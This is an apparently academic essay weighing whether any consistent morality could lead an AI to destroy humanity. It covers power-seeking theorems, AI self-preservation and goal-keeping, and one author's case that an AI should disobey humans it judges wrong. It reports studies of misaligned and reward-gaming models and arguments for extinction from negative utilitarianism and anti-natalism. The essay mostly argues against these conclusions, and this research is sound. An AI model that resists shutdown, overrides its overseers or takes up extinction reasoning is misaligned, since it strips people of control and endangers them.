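Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligent beings need values to decide what to pay attention to. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, and no computer could examine them all. The real world is far more complicated than chess, but animals cope because evolution gave them tastes, fears and other preferences that rule out most options before the animals think about them.

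Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his example, a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible won't propose using human flesh, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter. But what matters depends on the task. A chess program ignores bad moves without caring about anyone, and a pickpocket looks for open handbags. His argument about language models also depends on what they learn from. If they get their values from human writing, those values come from the writing, not from their intelligence, and a model that learned from different texts could have different values.

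Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers two ways an AI might come to share human values without being forced to. One is that objective moral truths exist and humans and AIs could both discover them, much as they could prove the same theorem. Sekatskaya gives this "a decent chance" of bringing humans and AIs into agreement, but adds that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it. An AI that discovered the moral truth would also have a duty to disobey humans who told it to act wrongly.

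Alternatively, AIs might arrive at something like human morality because it helps agents live together. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because those shapes work well in water. Similarly, any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. But this rule protects only the group, and a superintelligence that no longer needed humans might not count them as members.

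Sekatskaya takes this worry seriously, because an AI that can rewrite itself could delete its moral sense. She compares this to a pill that would stop people caring about babies. People who love babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and an AI that truly cared about humans would likewise refuse to delete that care. Like Häggström's point about paperclips, this argument relies on the idea that an agent usually has reason to keep whatever values it already has. It explains how good values could last in a superintelligence, but not how the superintelligence would acquire them. Sekatskaya thinks they won't last if people coerce AIs, and she argues for giving advanced AIs legal rights.

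### Neither kind nor hostile

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that a superintelligence might not be kind. It counts equally against the idea that a superintelligence would have to turn on humanity. If more or less any final goal is compatible with great intelligence, then so is the goal of protecting humans for as long as the sun lasts. An AI with that goal could read the whole history of war and factory farming, understand it better than any historian, and remain as devoted to us as before. (It might still be true that most goals would lead an AI to seek resources that humans need, but that would be a danger from its plans and not from its moral insight.)

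Someone who thinks that intelligence would reveal humanity's guilt therefore has to reject the thesis, most likely by defending realism and the claim that moral truths motivate whoever knows them. Even then, the AI would turn against humanity only if the moral truth required it. Häggström contrasts the Ten Commandments with hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. An AI bound by the Commandments couldn't murder anyone, however much suffering that would prevent, while one bound by hedonistic utilitarianism might have to turn us all into something happier. Intelligence would help an AI find out which of these moralities is true, if either is, but wouldn't make either true.

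## Do most possible value systems threaten humanity, even if none has to?

Whether most possible value systems threaten humanity depends on how you count them. Some mathematical results suggest that agents with random goals would often seek power, which could be very dangerous for us. But an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of another goal needn't think that harming humans is right, and the consistency argument is about what is right.

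### Hostile and indifferent

Suppose an AI wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, discusses Bostrom's version of this example, in which the AI cooperates with people until destroying them would produce more digits. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, repeats Yudkowsky's summary of the danger, which is that the AI would have no feelings about you either way but could use your atoms for something else.

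We can compare this AI with two others. Let *d* be the number of digits it calculates, in billions, and let *h* be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't:

| AI | Utility | When it would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | *d* − 10*h* | Whenever this costs it fewer than 10 billion digits |
| Indifferent | *d* | Whenever this gains it any digits at all |
| Protective | *d* + 10*h* | Only if this gains it more than 10 billion digits |

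An indifferent AI with a better planet to compute on and no use for Earth would have no reason to harm us, but a hostile AI would still come back to do so.

Arguments about AI risk usually concern the indifferent AI, which has no opinion on whether humans deserve to die or whether the world would be better without them. If it killed us, that would show that we had built something dangerous, but it would tell us no more about morality than a flood does. The consistency argument needs moral frameworks that count our destruction as right. (They needn't be hostile, since a moral theory could value human happiness and still judge that something else outweighs it.)

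### Is power useful for almost everything?

Someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals might still expect it to be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Bostrom lists preserving themselves, keeping their current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. Self-preservation, for example, would help an AI whether its goal was to calculate pi or to plant roses, because it can't do either once someone has switched it off.

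Philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning to reach much happier conclusions. Sharadin points out that Kant, on a common reading, thought everyone sometimes needs help, whatever their goals, and so has reason to want a world where people help one another. Rawls argued that people would want certain "primary goods" whatever their plans in life, and used this to defend principles of justice.

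*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help most agents achieve their goals.
- Most agents would pursue power.
- Most agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last of these makes catastrophe likely, and it doesn't follow from the others. Nearly everyone would find stolen money useful, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Gallow adds that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the time.

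Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about their competitors' people. This is only partly reassuring, because the protective AI in the table also cares about us but would still kill everyone for 11 billion digits.

Sharadin objects that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose you are told that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are. This is alarming until you learn that the alternative was cooking and eating poison. Likewise, acquiring vast resources helps with almost any goal if the alternative is having none. But an AI will rarely face that choice, and people could make it rarer by guaranteeing every AI a basic income.

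Sharadin rejects the dangerous claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars won't make him any more likely to get it than one dollar will. Gallow has a similar example in which an AI wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and taking over the world first would only delay it.

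These examples work because the goals are small and urgent. An AI with the goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible can always benefit from another computer, and it has no deadline. Sharadin replies that we have no reason to think a large share of possible goals are open-ended like this. He may be right, but people might well build AIs with open-ended goals they find useful, such as making as much money as possible.

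### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the matter with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, which is the best possible plan for collecting reward. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state on, averaged over the rewards the states might have.

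Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. Having more options therefore gives an agent more power.

Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by taking one and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18.

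They proved that results like this hold much more generally. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most ways of assigning rewards, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most of these rewards are unrelated to the game's real score.

The theorems apply only to optimal policies, which trained systems rarely follow, and they assume the agent can always tell which state it is in. They also give every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues say some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but state that they haven't proved that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

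*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* finds a deeper problem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are only three others, the AI's highest reward will be in Dreamland for 97% of shuffles. The same reasoning would then imply that most AIs would rush to get in, and that we could make them safe by telling them about it.

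It's much more plausible that a clever AI would see little difference between counting its fortieth sheep and counting its forty-first, and would treat the whole of Dreamland much like being switched off. But if 97 similar states shouldn't count for much more than one, we can't learn much from counting states about whether an AI would accept being switched off.

### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it. The expected value is the same for every world, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and knowing how much Sia wants one world doesn't help us predict how much she wants another.

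With these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision, such as exterminating humanity or dancing the Macarena. Gallow also thinks Sia may care about her acts themselves as well as their consequences. For example, she might dislike interrupting her calculations to turn people into computers, however many more digits they would help her calculate.

Gallow finds three kinds of bias when Sia has more than two options or a series of choices. One is that she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, though this effect can be small. In one illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doesn't think this bias makes her likely to wipe us out, since nobody can be sure how humans would respond to an attempt.

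She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can later choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps them, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. She is then comparing the better of two random numbers with a single one. If all three come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she wants it more than the other nine. The probability of that is 1/10.

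Gallow shows that this bias need not amount to seeking power or trying to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette offers more choices later, so the bias makes her more likely to choose it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) also challenges the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that abandoning a goal isn't in itself a failure of instrumental rationality. If you stop wanting to be a doctor, it isn't irrational to skip the entrance exam. This seems right once the goal is gone, but it's less convincing when an agent knows today that someone will change its goal tomorrow, because the agent still has the goal and can see that the change would get in the way of achieving it.

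Gallow's results are a useful corrective to the view that catastrophe follows from instrumental rationality alone, but they depend heavily on his assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. If Sia wants gold, she will probably want it in many worlds, so learning that she likes one world full of gold should make us expect her to like another. Treating her desires as independent removes most of the patterns that would make a resource useful for many goals.

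### More power or different power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption of independence. It assumes only that shuffling the utilities among outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that no assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. It defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

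Suppose an agent could do everything from position A that it could do from position B, and more. The paper proves that a random agent choosing between them is more likely than not to choose A. If A widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

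Most real choices differ from this because they open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

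Someone who is easy to please might think three outcomes are perfect, with a utility of 1, and one is terrible, with a utility of 0. The veto gives her an expected utility of 1 and the boost only 5/6. Someone who is hard to please might think only one outcome is perfect and the other three are terrible. The veto gives him an expected utility of 1/3 and the boost 1/2.

We therefore can't predict which power a random agent would choose unless we know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please. The paper proves that no way of ranking every position by power avoids this problem. It concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, since almost any agent would want to be able to bring about almost anything. It is much less informative about an AI in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other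 things, such as a quiet life.

Even absolute power doesn't have to take anything away from anyone else. If some friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping one of them suggested, each of them has complete power over the pizza. But people who want different things and won't give way can't all have this power, and an AI that wanted the whole Earth for its computers would conflict with everyone who lives here.

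### How many futures are there?

Even the claim that an AI with random goals would probably prefer a world without humans depends on how we divide up the future. Suppose there are *N* ways things could end up, and living humans exist in *k* of them. If the AI's utilities for these futures are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each future is equally likely to be its favourite:

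P(the AI's favourite future includes humans) = *k*/*N*

Suppose someone lists four possible futures for the Earth: humans live on, computers cover it, factories cover it, or nothing lives there. Humans exist in one of the four, so the probability that a random AI would prefer a future with humans is 1/4, and most would prefer one without us.

A historian might object that "humans live on" is more than one future and divide it into six, in which people live in democracies, empires, monasteries, villages, floating cities or colonies on Mars. Humans now exist in six of nine futures, so the probability has risen to 6/9, or about 67%. Most random AIs would now prefer a world with us in it, even though neither the world nor the AIs have changed. An engineer could lower the probability again by counting each kind of factory as a separate future.

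The obvious solution is to count every physically possible arrangement of atoms. Far more of these arrangements lack humans than contain them, so *k*/*N* would be tiny. People may have this in mind when they say that most goals would be fatal to us.

However, nearly all of these arrangements also lack computers, factories and AIs. If each had its own random value, moving one atom could turn the best possible world into one of the worst. Nobody could describe such a goal, let alone train an AI to have it. An agent with a recognisable goal values similar futures similarly, so the number of futures matters much less. If the AI values all six of the historian's futures exactly alike, they count as a single draw, and the probability returns to 1/4. To know which futures an AI would treat alike, we need to know something about its values, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

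Counting arrangements of atoms gives the same result for any particular object as it does for humans. Most arrangements don't include the Eiffel Tower, for example, but nobody thinks that every consistent morality endorses demolishing it.

An AI can prefer a future that happens not to include us without being hostile to us. If two futures are identical except that people are in agony in one of them, then on Gallow's assumptions, an AI with random desires is as likely to prefer the one with agony as the one without. Building an AI this way would be terrifying, but half of the possible AIs would share our preference.

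*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry, so nobody needs to establish a claim about "most" goals. The consistency argument would need a much stronger claim, because it is about every consistent morality.

### What do trained systems value?

Nobody builds an AI by choosing its values at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates why this matters with someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

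Training can still go wrong. The same paper describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, and then, when there were plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. These agents learned goals that were close to what their designers wanted, rather than random, but the differences mattered.

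The paper argues that such mistakes should become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. It reports a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, the model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that it understood what people would want, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it really had that much power.

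An experiment on the same model had less comforting results. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or the fate of humanity. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, and gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

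The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just a habit of writing bad code. This counts against the hope that capable models will misgeneralise only in small ways.

It also shows that a trained model can express hostility to humans, which is closer than indifference to what the consistency argument requires. But the model became hostile because of the examples people gave it, not because it reasoned carefully about morality. And it was inconsistent, since most of its answers to the same questions weren't hostile.

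In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then looked for utilities that would predict each model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

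Larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a model's choices among three outcomes formed a cycle. If a coin toss decided each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

These results are striking, but the design leaves doubt about what they measure. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for "no preference". If a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album were forced to name one, her answer might tell us little about what she values. The answers are also stated preferences, which may not match what the models would do, just as people who say they would rather go to the gym don't always go.

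Mazeika and colleagues report disturbing cases in which models with coherent preferences valued AIs above humans, despite their developers' efforts to prevent harmful outputs. They also changed one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, even in situations it wasn't trained on.

It is still unclear how far such changes last in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of improving older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct fell almost to zero in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Training on cases that closely resembled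 the test improved the model's score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He said alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If so, an AI that treats people well in every situation its developers have tested might still treat them badly in one they haven't thought of.

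## When do theories focused on suffering or harm favour extinction?

Theories focused on suffering or harm favour extinction when they give happiness no weight, or too little to make up for the bad things in human lives. People can consistently reject that weighting. Utilitarian versions of these theories would also permit killing people to cause extinction if that had the best results, but other versions need not.

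### A duty to destroy the world?

Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the case of a ruler whose weapon could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so the ruler would reduce suffering by using the weapon. Popper's principle would make this a duty, but Smart thought it would plainly be wicked.

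Smart's example relies on these premises:

1. The right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering.
2. Humanity's future will contain some suffering.
3. The ruler can end that future without causing more suffering than this prevents.

Nobody will deny the second premise, and the third is part of the story, so the obvious one to reject is the first. Popper himself had two further principles, which Smart summed up as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and blowing up the world seems to violate both. Smart answered that anyone who took the principle about suffering seriously would let it override the others. But that is a claim about the principles' relative weight, and Popper could consistently weigh them differently.

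Philosophers distinguish strong negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, from weak forms that count happiness too but give it less weight. Let *P* be the happiness in humanity's future and *S* the suffering, and suppose it takes *k* units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. If an empty world has a value of 0, the value of carrying on is:

Strong: −*S*

Weak: *P* − *kS*

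On the strong view, painless destruction is better whenever *S* is above zero, even if the future is a paradise in which one person will stub a toe. On the weak view, it depends on the numbers. If the future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, destruction is better only if *k* is more than 10. (Some negative utilitarians hold instead that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering, in which case a single future torture victim might be enough.)

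In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends giving happiness no weight by denying that happiness exists. He writes that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. When he has achieved something important, his main feeling has been relief, and if he called a visit to a spa pleasant, he would mean only that it involved less discomfort than usual. Many people will find this hard to recognise in their own lives, since laughing at a joke doesn't usually seem like relief from anything. Knutsson accepts that others describe their experiences differently, and says that the disagreement seems to come down to fundamental judgements, in which case neither side is being inconsistent.

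Knutsson mainly argues that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally. Traditional utilitarianism too implies that killing everyone painlessly would be right if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. It can also favour killing everyone to make room for happier beings, which Knutsson finds worse. He thinks killing is least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder.

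Knutsson is right that the two theories share the problem, but his examples don't make Smart's ruler look much better. The vet kills the animal for its own sake, and the officer kills an attacker to protect other people. The ruler would kill billions of people who threaten nobody and mostly want to live. Johan Gustafsson grants that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that his new examples also have counterparts, and that the counterparts are worse.

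Negative utilitarians can also say that nobody will ever be in the ruler's position. A real attempt to kill everyone would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. People who want to reduce suffering will also achieve more by cooperating with those who have other values. Knutsson thinks both kinds of utilitarian can make such replies. These replies may show that a negative utilitarian shouldn't try to end the world in practice, but the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it did minimise suffering.

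If extinction would be better, strict negative utilitarianism permits bringing it about, because the theory has no other test of right and wrong. People who share its concern with suffering but reject this conclusion have to change the theory. Clark Wolf suggests adding rights, so that policymakers have no authority to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces the focus on painful experience with a theory based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

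Someone who counts frustrated preferences instead of pain, and only minimises the total, would still have to press the button, even though the explosion would frustrate nearly everyone's wish to go on living. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist point out that if humanity continues, future people will have frustrated preferences too, probably far more than the explosion would cause.

### Better never to have been

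The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar view of extinction without claiming that only suffering matters. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that having children is always wrong, a position called anti-natalism. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, calls Benatar's two main arguments the argument from asymmetry and the argument from the appalling quality of our lives.

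The asymmetry is between pain and pleasure that never happen:

| | If someone exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is neither good nor bad, because nobody misses it |

On this account, never existing has an advantage over existing because it involves no pain, and it has no disadvantage because nobody is deprived of the pleasure. The argument applies to every life that contains any pain, even one with ninety happy years and a single toothache.

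Benatar thinks the asymmetry explains some common reactions. We feel sorry for people we learn are suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. Most of us also think it would be wrong to create a child certain to be miserable, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one.

A critic can accept all of these reactions and still reject the table. The reason not to create a miserable child may be that her pain would be bad, and we needn't add that its absence is good when nobody exists to benefit. The right-hand column would then contain nothing good or bad, and a life with much more pleasure than pain would compare well with never existing. Benatar could still insist that the absence of pain is good, but the critic can deny this without contradicting anything else she believes.

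His other argument is that human lives are much worse than people think. He says we remember the good parts too readily, get used to bad circumstances, and compare ourselves with people who are worse off. These biases may well be real, but they don't show that most lives are bad, because a life can be worse than the person living it thinks and still be good.

Benatar concludes from these arguments that it would be better if humans became extinct, and better if this happened sooner, all else being equal. But the last people on Earth could have dreadful lives, with nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them, so he allows that having some children might be justified to make the population shrink gradually.

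Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction". He accepts only the first, because a life that wasn't worth starting may still be worth continuing. Similarly, someone who should never have bought a dog may still be wrong to abandon it. Once a person exists, death can be bad for her both because it deprives her of any good things still to come and because it annihilates her.

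Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, examines whether these two accounts of death can stop anti-natalism from implying that people would be better off dead. The first fits awkwardly with Benatar's pessimism, because if most of what lies ahead of us is bad, death deprives us of some good things but spares us more bad ones. The second avoids this problem, but it requires annihilation to be bad enough to outweigh decades of a life that Benatar considers awful.

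Even if both accounts failed, it wouldn't follow that anyone may kill. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would be better for her. To infer that an act is permitted because it would be better, Benatar's critics would need a principle he rejects.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) makes this kind of step explicit. If whether a choice is right depends closely on how good its outcome is, then anti-natalists must say that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong. Roberts accepts the connection only provisionally, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It would probably be better if you gave a kidney to a stranger, but most people don't think you have to, and hardly anyone thinks a hospital may take it by force.

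### The harm that humans do

Benatar's arguments so far concern what existence does to the person who exists. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, turns to what people do to everyone else:

1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm.
2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, both to one another and to animals.
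3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

"Presumptive" means that something else could outweigh the duty, though Benatar thinks this happens very rarely, if ever.

The second premise looks strong. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, most of them chickens. Knutsson reports estimates of how well American farm animals live, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields:

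| Animal | Shields's score | Norwood's score |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |
| Dairy cattle | 0 | 4 |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Caged laying hens | −7 | −8 |
| Fish | −7 | not listed |
| Meat chickens | −8 | 3 |

These scores are two people's judgements, and they differ by 11 points on chickens raised for meat. Knutsson thinks Norwood's scores are too generous. But even Norwood gives pigs and caged hens negative scores, which suggests that these animals would be better off not existing.

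A critic can accept these figures but reject the first premise. Most of this harm comes from particular practices, such as farming animals, which people could stop without dying out. Benatar would presumably reply that people show little sign of stopping. But a couple deciding whether to have a child aren't deciding for the whole species, and they may have good reason to expect that a child they raise as a vegan will do more good than harm.

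The argument also leaves out wild animals, whose lives may be no better. Many species have far more young than can survive. If a pair of frogs lays 10,000 eggs in their lifetime and the population stays the same size, about 9,998 of the offspring die before they breed. We don't know how much a tadpole suffers, if at all, but starvation, disease and predators also kill many animals that clearly can suffer.

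Whether human absence would raise or lower this suffering is unclear. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides:

- If only humans died out, forests and wetlands would spread, and there would be room for more wild animals to suffer.
- Humans are the only species that might one day help wild animals, and extinction would end that possibility.
- If all sentient life on Earth died, animals that suffer could evolve again.
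- Humans who survived might settle other planets and take suffering with them, or might reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere.

David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, hopes that people will use biotechnology to end suffering in all living things, so he wants humanity to survive. Someone who expects people to build factory farms on other planets could share all his values and want humanity to go extinct. They would disagree about facts that nobody can establish yet, so concern for animals doesn't by itself settle whether humans should disappear.

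Even if human absence would be better for animals, Benatar's conclusion applies only to creating people. Suppose a couple know that any child they had would carry a deadly infectious disease. They may have a duty not to conceive, but that does not make it permissible to kill people who already carry the disease.

### When harms count for more than benefits

Many people reject utilitarianism because they think it makes harming people too easy to justify. Deontological theories hold that acts can be right or wrong for reasons other than how good their consequences are. The strictest versions forbid killing an innocent person even to save a million others. Moderate versions instead rely on the harm-benefit asymmetry, the claim that reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. On these versions, killing one person to save one other is wrong, but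 killing one to save a million may be permissible.

It seems an unlikely basis for wanting fewer people. But D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, shows how it can lead to anti-natalism:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
3. By the harm-benefit asymmetry, a harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
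4. The expected benefits of life to the child aren't dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having a child is impermissible.

This is easier to accept than Benatar's claim that most lives are very bad, because it could apply to a life that is good overall. Let *B* be the benefits in a life, *H* the harms, and *w* how many times more a harm counts than an equal benefit. Creating the life is permissible only if:

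*B* − *wH* ≥ 0

Suppose a child can expect benefits of 100 and harms of 30. If harms count double, the result is 100 − 60 = 40, and her parents may have her. If harms count four times as much, the result is 100 − 120 = −20, and they may not. The break-even weight is 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3. Two deontologists who agree about the child's benefits and harms can therefore disagree about whether her parents may have her, and both can be consistent.

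The fourth step is the easiest to deny. *B* and *H* are very hard to measure, and many people live long lives with little serious pain. If the harms in the example were 10 instead of 30, the break-even weight would rise to 10. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, also suggests letting people judge the harms in their own lives. If a woman is delighted to be alive and doesn't much mind her troubles, it would be odd to tell her that, because of them, her parents wronged her by having her.

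The third step is also doubtful when the harms and benefits go to the same person. The asymmetry seems most convincing when someone hurts one person to help another, as when a doctor takes a healthy man's organs to save three patients. But parents may put their daughter through a painful operation even if it will do her only somewhat more good than harm. An anti-natalist could answer that the operation saves the girl from something worse, whereas nobody needs saving from never existing. But parents may also take her skiing, even though it will bruise her and doesn't save her from anything worse.

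Benatar's asymmetry implies that extinction would be better, but D'Alessandro's argument doesn't, because its extra weight on harms applies to what an agent does, not to how good the world is. Without that weight, the life in the example contains 70 more units of good than bad. If harms count fourfold, it would be wrong for her parents to create that life, but the world could still be worse without it. Everyone might then have a duty not to have children even though the resulting extinction would be a great loss.

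Such a view offers little support for killing. If a life like this one would bring more good than bad, preventing it provides no benefit that could justify murder. Most deontologists also treat such duties as side constraints on each person's own conduct, so someone who thought having children was wrong would have to remain childless but wouldn't be entitled to kill prospective parents.

D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers defend an exception, under which we should violate a few people's rights now if this is the only way to stop ourselves from violating more rights later. Suppose a fertility doctor becomes an anti-natalist and realises that she will help to create thousands of people if she keeps working. She can avoid this by retiring, so even under this exception she does not need to harm her patients.

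A moderate deontologist who also accepted Benatar's view of human lives would have more difficulty avoiding the conclusion that killing everyone is justified. She already thinks it may be right to kill one person to save a million, and there could be tens of thousands of future people for each person alive today. To avoid the conclusion, she needs to add that preventing somebody's existence is not the same as saving them, because there is nobody to save. This is consistent with her other beliefs.

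### Should we all sit still?

If creating one person is wrong because of the harms that follow, nearly everything else we do might be wrong too. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) presents this as a problem for deontology and doesn't recommend acting on it.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket for milk. You slightly delay some other drivers, and a few of them conceive a child later that day. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. This child grows up, affects other people's journeys, and has children and grandchildren. Some of the people who exist because of your trip will kill someone in a car crash. Others will save lives or take the place of somebody who would have driven worse.

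MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling enchanted dice. You get $1 for rolling. If the result is below average, you save a life, and otherwise you kill someone. Most deontologists would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

The argument uses three principles about harms and benefits:

- The reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
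- The reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons for causing an equal benefit.
- The reasons for causing a benefit are no stronger than the reasons for allowing someone else to cause it.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the last principle with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, although you won't be the one who saves them.

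Imagine that the future will contain ten extra deaths and ten extra rescues whether you go out or not. If you go out, you cause them, and if you stay at home, you only allow them. With harms that you cause counting double, the totals are:

Going out: 10 − (2 × 10) = −10

Staying at home: 10 − 10 = 0

The milk is worth far less than the difference, so you should stay at home. By the same reasoning, you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen mention the Jain practice of *sallekhana*, in which a person sits motionless until they starve, harming no living thing. If everyone did this, humanity would soon go extinct.

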